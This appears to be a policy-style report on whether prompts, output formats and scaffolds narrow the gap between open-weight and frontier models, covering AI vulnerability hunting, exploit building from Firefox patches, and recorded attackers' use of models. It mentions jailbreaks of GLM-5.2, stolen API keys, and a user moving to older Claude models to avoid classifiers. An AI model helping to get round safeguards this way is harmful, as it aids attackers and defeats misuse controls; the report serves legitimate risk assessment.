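The public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI doesn't explain why, but because of this loss of detail, not every reply to a jailbreak should count as successful misuse. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

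### How output constraints work

To get better work from a model that complies, a user can ask it to reason step by step, show it solved examples, or specify the format of its answer. The loosest way to specify a format is to put a template or length limit in the prompt, which the model may not follow. A schema is more exact because it lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each one, often in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The strictest method is constrained decoding, in which the software running the model prevents it from breaking the format.

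A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for every token that would break the format, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the tokens that the format allows, then the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the format allows t, and 0 if it doesn't

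Suppose a model is answering a maths question and gives "14" a probability of 30%, "27" a probability of 20%, and various words the remaining 50%. If the format allows only numbers, the probabilities of the two numbers are divided by their total, Z = 0.5, so "14" rises to 60% and "27" to 40%. "14" is still one and a half times as likely as "27". The constraint removes the words but gives the model no new information about which number is right.

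The person who writes the constraint can put knowledge into it, though. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a puzzle about the last letters of four names and allowed only four-letter answers. This ruled out impossible answers and improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of the puzzle, so it would be hard to repeat on a task where nobody knows what a right answer looks like.

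### When formats make answers worse

The format a prompt asks for often affects whether the answer is right, even though it shouldn't. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models on maths, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a set format lowered the average accuracy of every open-weight model but slightly raised that of three of the four closed models.

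Qwen3-32B averaged 67.1% when it could answer freely and 61.3% when it had to follow a required format. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 78.6% to 79.8%, so the gap between them grew from 11.5 points to 18.5. Neither is among the most capable models of its kind, and Lee and colleagues warn that larger open-weight models may behave differently.

Researchers disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers models' scores more. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the prompt. In their tests, asking for a format lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for constrained decoding. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, found the reverse on competition maths. Asking for JSON lowered six open-weight models' scores by at most 5.2 points, but enforcing it lowered them by another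 9 to 28.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcing an output format can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format. Suppose the model would write the correct answer in the required format with probability P. Constrained decoding divides P at every step by Z, the total probability the model gives to the tokens the format allows. Since Z is never more than 1, the result is never less than P.

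These findings may be consistent if what matters most is whether the model has room to reason. Lee and colleagues' formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. The schema in Reddy and colleagues' example has a single field for the final answer. The proof doesn't cover that case, because enforcing the schema from the first token leaves the model no room to reason.

Experiments on one closed model, GPT-4o mini, support this explanation. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the model solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could answer freely, but only 10% when a setting forced it to send its answer straight to a tool, which in practice meant writing no reasoning first.

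Models tend to write less reasoning when they must follow a format, even if the format leaves room for it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed a lot.

Constrained decoding may also make very small models less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on turning requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for the format, the model always followed it and got 91.5% of the entries right. Under constrained decoding, the format was still always valid, but only 48% of the entries were right. Nearly all the mistakes were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

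A difference in room to reason can't easily explain this result, because both versions required the same calendar entry. Reddy and colleagues suggest instead that when Z is small, the software forces the model to continue from text it would hardly ever have written, which may make its later choices worse.

The calendar test also shows that a valid format is a poor sign of a good answer, since a calendar program would have accepted every wrong entry. In Ray's larger test of three such models, constrained decoding raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11%. One of the three did better with the constraint because it followed the format so poorly without it.

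### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model answer freely, then have it put the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it significantly in two. This method brought Qwen3-32B back to slightly above its original score.

Much of the improvement from letting a model write a free draft first restores accuracy lost to the output format. Reddy and colleagues used this method to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15% to 38.2% on competition maths, but the same model had scored 45.6% with a plain prompt and no format. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, also well below the 76% it had scored with a plain prompt.

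Stronger models need this help less often, but output constraints can still lower their scores. Fan gave several closed models a long JSON template for hard competition maths. The template barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which was 89.3% without it and 88.7% with it, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%.

Haiku's fall seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result for the same model, but Fan found that it happened largely because a length limit cut off the answers. Length limits can't fully explain such falls, because GPT-4o mini fell by 28 points even with plenty of space.

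Fan argues that an output format lowers accuracy when a problem is close to the limit of what the model can do. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on harder competition problems, which fits the argument, although the difference was only seven answers out of 133. If Fan is right, the same format can lower accuracy for both small and frontier models, but frontier models are affected only on harder problems.

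Training also matters. Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding in XML, another text format, cut the maths score of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 nano by 59 points. The model wrote placeholder text instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano lost less than two points. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

### A fair test of whether the gap narrows

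A fair test applies the technique to both models and compares the gap F − W before and after, where F is the frontier model's score and W is the weaker model's.

Suppose a technique raises the weaker model's score from 40 to 60 and the frontier model's from 70 to 80. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, so the technique closes one third of it. Someone who tries the technique only on the weaker model would compare its new score of 60 with the frontier model's old score of 70, and wrongly conclude that the technique closes two thirds of the gap.

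In its maths tests, CAISI used an answer format recommended by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, which asks for an explanation, the exact answer and then the model's confidence in it. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the format. CAISI doesn't say whether it also used the format for the other models. GLM-5.2 was within three points of each of the leading American models on all three tests, so using the format for GLM-5.2 alone could have changed which model came out ahead.

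In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did apply the same prompting techniques to open-weight and closed models. They tested two open-weight and four closed models on seven benchmarks in reasoning, maths and medicine. They prompted the models in five ways, ranging from a plain question to an automatic search for the best instructions and examples. The table shows the test above applied to each model's average score with the plain prompt and with its best prompt.

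| Models compared | Gap before | If only the open-weight model gets the better prompt | If both do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.0 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 4B and o3-mini | 23.1 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The better prompts closed only about a quarter of the gap between Llama and Claude, and even that could be noise, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. The one-sided comparison overstates the narrowing and makes Llama look almost level with Claude.

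Better prompts closed nearly half of the gap between Qwen3 4B, a small model, and Claude. Claude's odds of a right answer were 2.0 times Qwen's with the plain prompt and 1.5 times with the best prompts, so the gap didn't narrow just because scores bunched together near 100%.

Most of Qwen's improvement came from asking it to reason step by step, which raised its score from 49.3% to 59%. Searching for better instructions and examples added only 1.4 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons without being asked, gained 2.3 points from its best prompt. GLM-5.2 and the current frontier models also reason before they answer, so telling them to reason step by step probably won't narrow the gap between them in the same way.

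### Why the results vary

The same technique can narrow the gap on one task and widen it on another. When Reddy and colleagues let models write a free draft before using the required format, the gap between the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters fell from 37 points to 21 on grade-school word problems. On problems that required an algebraic expression, the gap rose from 25 points to 30.

Prompts with solved examples seem to help weaker models more at writing code. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that they mostly helped smaller or less capable models, while GPT-4o gained little or got worse. Prompts that added new information still helped GPT-4o slightly. In *DRAGON* (2026), which tests whether models can find the evidence for an answer in a diagram, prompting improved scores but didn't close the gap. On questions about maps, Claude Opus 4.6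 scored 21.8 and the best open-weight model 2.

A length limit can favour the larger model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) selected, from 1,485 benchmark problems, 115 on which small models had beaten large ones. He then asked seven open-weight models for short answers, with a limit of 50 words for maths. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim argues that writing too much leads large models to wrong answers on problems they could otherwise get right.

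The length-limit experiment used problems chosen because large models did badly on them with the original prompt. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so almost any new prompt would have improved the scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a length limit helps large models on ordinary problems.

The "before" score can also be misleading, because it usually comes from asking for the final answer alone, and many models reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 36 models gained from step-by-step reasoning. To measure performance without reasoning, Ariel and colleagues also tried starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words, which left no room for reasoning.

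Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning by the first method and 16 points by the second. Switching methods reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. On grade-school maths, the less capable models tended to gain more by the usual method, but the more capable ones gained more when Ariel and colleagues cut the answers short. The same technique could therefore appear to narrow the gap or widen it, depending on how researchers measured the starting point.

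Someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best prompt they can find. The gap that remains when both models perform at their best is therefore more useful for estimating the value of the access barrier than the share of the gap a technique closes. For Qwen3 4B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the remaining gap was 9.4 points.

### From harmless tasks to misuse

None of these experiments on prompts and formats used a harmful task, so their results are only indirect evidence about misuse. The persuasion trials are closer to misuse, and in them the same prompt helped some models and hurt others. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried several ways to get more hacking ability from the model without further training, but these added at most four points.

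In biology, prompts and output constraints seem unlikely to make up for what small models don't know. Aali and colleagues found that, with its best prompt, Qwen3 4B gained 23.7 points on a test of general reasoning but only 4.5 on finding errors in medical notes, where they suspect models lack the necessary knowledge. Constraining the format can make a wrong answer look more orderly, but that doesn't help a novice who can't tell it's wrong.

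Formats matter more in hacking because a model usually works by sending commands to tools, which may reject a command in the wrong format. Constrained decoding can prevent these failures, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right command. Ray's calendar test suggests it may sometimes make a very small model's choices worse.

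## What scaffolds change in the search for software flaws

A scaffold can run a program and pass the result back to the model, giving it evidence about whether its answer is right. A prompt or an output format changes what the model writes but provides no such evidence. The search for software flaws is the only field close to misuse in which several people have varied the scaffold in public tests.

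Finding a flaw in a large program takes four kinds of work: choosing which code to examine, forming a hypothesis about what is wrong, testing it, and discarding false alarms. The model usually forms the hypotheses. The model, ordinary software, or the person who built the scaffold can do the rest, so much of the work behind a discovery credited to a model may have been done by that software or person.

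False alarms take up people's time because someone has to read each report. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's complaint that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem" in code, while responding to it is slow and expensive. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Mythos Just Found 271 Bugs in Firefox in One Month*, early attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced an overwhelming number of false alarms because the models could only read the code. In 2026 Mozilla built a scaffold that let Mythos Preview test whether suspected flaws were real, and the model found 271 vulnerabilities in a month. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so it is unclear from this result how much each contributed.

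### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 described several flaws the model had found. Two of them, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, became test cases for whether such a model was needed to find them.

The company AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, replied within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported giving the faulty FreeBSD function (a self-contained piece of a program) and some explanation of its role to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight flagged the function as vulnerable. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

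The models differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, described the code as robust.

Fort also gave more than 25 models a short textbook exercise that looks vulnerable but isn't. The small gpt-oss-20b got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the GPT-5.4 models got it wrong. gpt-oss-120b also got it wrong, despite its success with OpenBSD. Fort concludes that no model is consistently the best at security work. One easy exercise is weak evidence for that, especially as large models have almost certainly seen it in training.

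After publication, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right about both versions in every run.

Those false alarms greatly weaken the original result, because a model that called everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that flagged the flaw and two thirds of the sound functions would raise 666 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still resembles a faulty one and AISLE's prompt, as Fort acknowledges, probably encouraged the models to find something.

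Fort argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". AISLE sells such a system, so it gains if customers believe this. However, Fort published the full transcripts, added the unfavourable test of the repaired code, and said plainly that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. He also reports that AISLE's system had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. But the system used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this doesn't show what it could do with open-weight models alone.

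Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE later claimed its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Even if that is true, a fair comparison would also need to run Mythos inside AISLE's system.

### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested models on the same two flaws without telling them where to look. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers three frontier models and two that Semgrep counts as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model made eight attempts to find each flaw given the whole file, then eight more given only the faulty function. The table counts the attempts in which a model reported the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw works.

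| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Gemini recognised the isolated FreeBSD function as faulty all eight times, but left out the part of the explanation that Semgrep was looking for. DeepSeek R1 failed to find the flaws in whole files. When given the OpenBSD function, it described the flaw correctly but, at least once, went on to conclude that the code was safe.

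Semgrep's own summary is harsher than the table because Semgrep wanted a complete explanation, and no model reliably gave one. Semgrep attributes AISLE's better results to prompts that described how the flaws worked.

The two companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In AISLE's test, many models recognised a flaw when given the right function, but giving them the function skips the hardest part of the search. Semgrep gave models a whole file and a plain prompt, without the scaffold that would normally help them search, and very few found the flaw.

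In Semgrep's test, narrowing where the models had to look made both frontier and open-weight models far more useful, but it did not close the gap between them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained at least as much as Qwen did. On the FreeBSD flaw, neither Opus nor Qwen had any successes before the search was narrowed, and afterwards Opus had two more than Qwen.

Semgrep recommends using ordinary software to select suspicious code before passing it to a model. The company sells code scanners, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Its results also quickly became outdated. By June, Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

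### A rerun on small models

AISLE also published a simple scanner that goes through a program file by file and checks its own findings several times. AISLE reported that gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw this way in two of three trials. *System Over Model, Tested* describes the results of a later test, in which an independent researcher ran the scanner on about 50 files (some 20,000 lines of code) with two models that each fit on one consumer graphics card.

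At first both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. Gemma 4 31B listed 157 suspicious places and kept 30 after checking, but the flaw wasn't among them because the model had hallucinated a safety check. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, identified the flaw but reached no firm conclusion about it, and the scanner dropped it.

Repeating the relevant steps gave different results. Gemma, which had missed the flaw in its first scan of the faulty file, found it in all 17 further scans. With gpt-oss-20b, the finding passed 11 of 14 further checks.

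The models still raised false alarms. The researcher read all 30 of Gemma's reports and found one real defect, unrelated to the flaw he was looking for. He then added a step in which the same model had to confirm that an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 reports to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. In five tests, the step kept Gemma's report of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

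That is good evidence that a scaffold can make a small model's output much more usable. The improvement may be smaller on other code, because the researcher designed the extra step after studying the false alarms from this code. He also knew which flaw he was looking for, and he teaches a course on building such systems. But the runs cost about $12 in total, so other people can afford to repeat the experiment.

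He found fewer false alarms on repaired code than AISLE had. Four of five small models distinguished the faulty function from the repaired one. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, got the repaired version wrong once and then right six times. In AISLE's tests, gpt-oss-20b failed the same comparison all three times, so the wording of the question probably matters a lot.

The rerun didn't include a frontier model, so it can't show whether the scaffold narrowed the gap.

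### What Mythos Preview added

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated finding vulnerabilities from building exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well, but Epoch found that several of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or nearly saturated tests.

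The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already examined curl, so there may have been little left to find.

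Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it produces fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. It attributes this partly to the model's skill with exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. A stronger model can therefore do some of the checking that a weaker model needs a scaffold for.

Fort had also treated exploit building as the likely boundary between Mythos and cheaper models. The models he tested suggested plausible approaches, but nobody tried them. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. All five authors work with Anthropic's red team, which has an interest in showing that its earlier warnings were right, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiments with the same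 model support their finding.

### A scaffold built by an expert

AISLE, Semgrep and the independent researcher all tested models on flaws that were already public, but a scaffold can also search for new ones. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes a scaffold that searched for zero-days, which are flaws the software's developers don't yet know about, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1. Provos is connected to the dispute because in 1998 he added the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw.

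In Provos's first attempt to find that flaw, Sonnet identified it but didn't produce a test to prove it, so he steered Opus by hand until it produced one. He used what he learned to improve the scaffold, which then ran its next investigations without steering. It found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects.

For one search, Provos replaced Claude with GLM-5.1 and changed nothing else. The open-weight model found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and wrote a test that confirmed it. Provos then switched to Opus 4.7, which he considers better at deep analysis, to judge how serious the flaw was. Opus eventually refused to help build a complete exploit.

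A run took about 10 million tokens with Opus or Sonnet, and cost $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1, the weaker model, averaged 27 million tokens per run over five runs, so a run cost about as much as one with Sonnet despite the lower price per token.

Provos ran GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers. He also tried a smaller model from the Qwen 3.5 family, but it couldn't run the workflow. In the rerun of AISLE's scanner, though, two small models managed a simpler process in which the software chose the next file and the model answered one question at a time. Scaffolds that leave more of the planning to the model seem to need a more capable model, which would limit how much they can help someone working privately on a home computer.

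These results show that GLM-5.1, using this scaffold, could find a real, previously unknown software flaw. We can't use them to compare it with Claude, because the models searched different software and Provos doesn't report how often each one failed. He has withheld the names of the affected projects while their developers prepare fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the details.

### From a published fix to an exploit

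Epoch AI's October study of Firefox used a much simpler scaffold and still got GLM-5.3 to build working exploits. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model received a few simple tools, the public information available on release day and one opening instruction, then worked without further help. Mozilla had published its security fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 identified the important ones and chose which flaws to combine.

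The researchers gave it up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took about 12. Each of the six exploits cost about $1,000, together only about 6% of the total spending on Firefox. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that this total was more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing might have to pay for some of the same preparation, though probably not for all of the research.

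The published fixes also showed the model roughly where to look, which the scaffold usually does. Attackers have this advantage too, so it doesn't make the test unrealistic, but it does make the result better evidence about turning known flaws into exploits than about finding unknown ones.

Attacking the latest Firefox versions did require an unknown flaw, and GLM-5.3 found the same one in every attempt. The attacks all relied on this flaw, so they shouldn't count as fully independent successes. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

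The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000 more. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

The Firefox tests did not include a frontier model. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, but the two results aren't comparable. Mythos Preview had to run its own code on the target, whereas GLM-5.3 had to steal a file, and it was free to choose among the fixes. The October study does show that a model Lee and Barry place 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking was good enough for this attack, with little expert guidance in its scaffold.

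### Repeated tries with a checker

Searching for software flaws suits cheap models partly because software can often check whether an attempt succeeded. If a model claims that some input crashes a program, the scaffold can test the claim by running the program on that input. The attacker can then make many attempts and ignore the failures.

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

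P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 10% and n = 20, this gives 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The table shows how three models would compare.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts widen the gap before they narrow it. The difference between the 10% model and the 50% model grows from 40 points with one try to 56 points with five, then shrinks to 12 with 20. It shrinks because the stronger model gets close to certain success first, while the weaker model's chances keep rising.

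A lower price can make the weaker model the better choice sooner. If each try costs a twentieth as much, 20 tries with a combined 88% chance of success cost the same as one try with a 50% chance. Semgrep makes the same point about a model that needs ten runs but costs a tenth as much. Five runs with Sonnet cost the same as one with Opus, by Provos's figures. If Opus succeeded half the time, Sonnet would need only a 13% chance per run to match it for the same money.

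The calculation assumes that the scaffold can detect a success. Without a reliable check, somebody has to read the reports from all 20 tries. In AISLE's test of the repaired code, three of the six models raised a false alarm in every run, so a majority vote among their repeated answers would have confirmed the mistake. Running the code is a much better check, but some flaws don't cause an obvious crash, and some software is hard to run in a test environment.

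It also assumes that failures are random. Suppose a model can find 20% of flaws, each with a 50% chance per try, and can never find the other 80%. Its average success rate is again 10%, but after 20 tries it will find only about 20% of the flaws, not 88%.

Gemma's first miss on the FreeBSD flaw was random, since it found the flaw in the next 17 scans. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure on the isolated OpenBSD function looks systematic, because it missed the flaw in all eight runs. A single success rate doesn't separate random failures from systematic ones, so measuring how much an attacker would gain from repetition requires several runs on each of many different flaws.

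Stronger models can also try repeatedly. If a frontier model finds a flaw 10% of the time and a cheap model finds it 0.1% of the time, 20 tries raise the frontier model's chance to 88% and the cheap model's to 2%. Repetition narrows the gap on flaws that a cheap model finds fairly often and widens it on flaws that a cheap model almost never finds.

### How much is human expertise

In most of these tests, people supplied much of what the cheap models lacked. AISLE chose the function and explained its role. Semgrep picked out the faulty function in its second round. The independent researcher worked out why the false alarms were false before adding a step to remove them, and Provos drew on decades of security experience. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits involved the least help of this kind, but they depended on published fixes and a test environment that had taken the researchers considerable effort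 to build.

No experiment has measured what share of the gain comes from human expertise. Researchers could measure this by giving the same models scaffolds built by novices and by experts, then testing the models on flaws that neither group knew about. Semgrep's results suggest that the share can be large, since most models almost always failed until a person picked out the function, and then often succeeded.

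The need for expertise is less of an obstacle once someone has built a scaffold and made it public. AISLE's scanner, Provos's framework and the extra step that removes false alarms are all public, so other users don't have to rediscover what the developers learned. They still need to set up the target, understand the results and handle anything the scaffold wasn't designed for. A general scaffold also can't contain a hint about a flaw that nobody has found.

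Frontier models gain from scaffolds too. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 benefited at least as much as Qwen when Semgrep narrowed the search, and Mozilla succeeded with Mythos Preview after building a way for the model to test suspected flaws. As Fort points out, Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos Preview also relied on a scaffold, which ranked files and checked for crashes. Comparing Mythos in that scaffold with a cheap model answering a single question therefore exaggerates the gap between the models.

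A scaffold seems most likely to narrow the gap when the stronger model can already do the task, the weaker one can do each step with guidance, and a program can check the result. Finding familiar kinds of flaws often meets these conditions. Finding subtler flaws and building long chains of exploits meet them less often, and on those tasks the same scaffold may widen the stronger model's lead.

Frontier models have also kept improving. In November 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mythos Preview had found hundreds in the same browser months earlier. Some of the new ones may have entered the code since then, and OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or searched for longer, but the earlier searches evidently left vulnerabilities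 that a stronger model could find.

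## Which models attackers have used

Most attackers in publicly reported cases used closed models with safeguards, and some stole access to them, even though open-weight models let attackers avoid bans and refusals. These cases are a skewed sample, because many come from companies that can see misuse of their own services but not what people do with a downloaded model.

The most detailed source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. Google reports on misuse of its own and other companies' models, for example in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026).

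### Recorded attacks

| Attacker | Reported by | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected state-sponsored spies, 2025 | Guru and colleagues | Claude | broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
| Suspected Russian spies | Anthropic | Claude | targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from one |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Anthropic | Claude | targeted about 50 organisations and found unknown flaws in a security product |
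| One French-speaking political activist | Anthropic | Claude, with stolen access | got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminal groups | Google Threat Intelligence Group | unidentified | built an exploit for an unknown flaw, but Google may have stopped them from using it |

Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and Claude let a few people do work that would once have needed a team. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. Much of the recorded misuse was therefore programming, which today's best open-weight models could probably do as well.

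Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models and cites their safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may well have worked, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the reporting period, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

In November 2026, Google announced what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google's researchers say that such tools can succeed on their own but leave a lot of evidence behind. Attackers who are willing to leave that evidence may also be willing to use a somewhat weaker model.

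### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends requests to an AI model while the malware is running. Google found at least five such families in 2025, using models such as Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*. The family that used Qwen belonged to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, which reported the malware in July 2025, found that it reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. By using a hosted service, APT28 gave up the privacy of running the model locally and risked being cut off by the hosting company.

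These programs didn't need a frontier model. Qwen2.5-Coder, released in 2024, only had to write routine commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to help it operate the victim's phone. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware and found no infected apps in its app store.

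Some apparent cases turn out to be research. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University had built the ransomware as a prototype, so it showed that such malware was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

Criminals' advertisements are also unreliable. Sellers of one dark-web toolkit described it as custom-made AI for attackers, but it ran on public models such as Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

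### Stolen and resold access

Many attackers work hard to keep using closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups linked to China experimenting with software that opens accounts automatically or pools many accounts. Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that marketplace prices for credentials more than doubled in 2026.

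This demand shows that attackers value closed models, but they may not need the extra ability. A stolen key also gives them free computing and makes their requests appear to come from the victim, so they get some of the anonymity of an open-weight model without needing their own hardware.

At least one group, made up of Russian-speaking criminals, clearly wanted the most capable model it could get. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

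In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher planning bird flu experiments was using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm, and it judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. Sonnet 4 was about a year old by then, so the best open-weight models were probably more capable. The researcher may also have been using one of those, which Anthropic couldn't have seen. If not, convenience or habit seems to have mattered more than the models' ability.

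### Using both kinds

Some people build a system with a closed model and run it on a local one. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform uses local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from programming with Claude but did not stop the surveillance. A Chinese weapons researcher connected targeting software written with Claude to a self-hosted model. In both cases the local model was almost certainly open-weight, because few people outside an AI company could run a capable model any other way.

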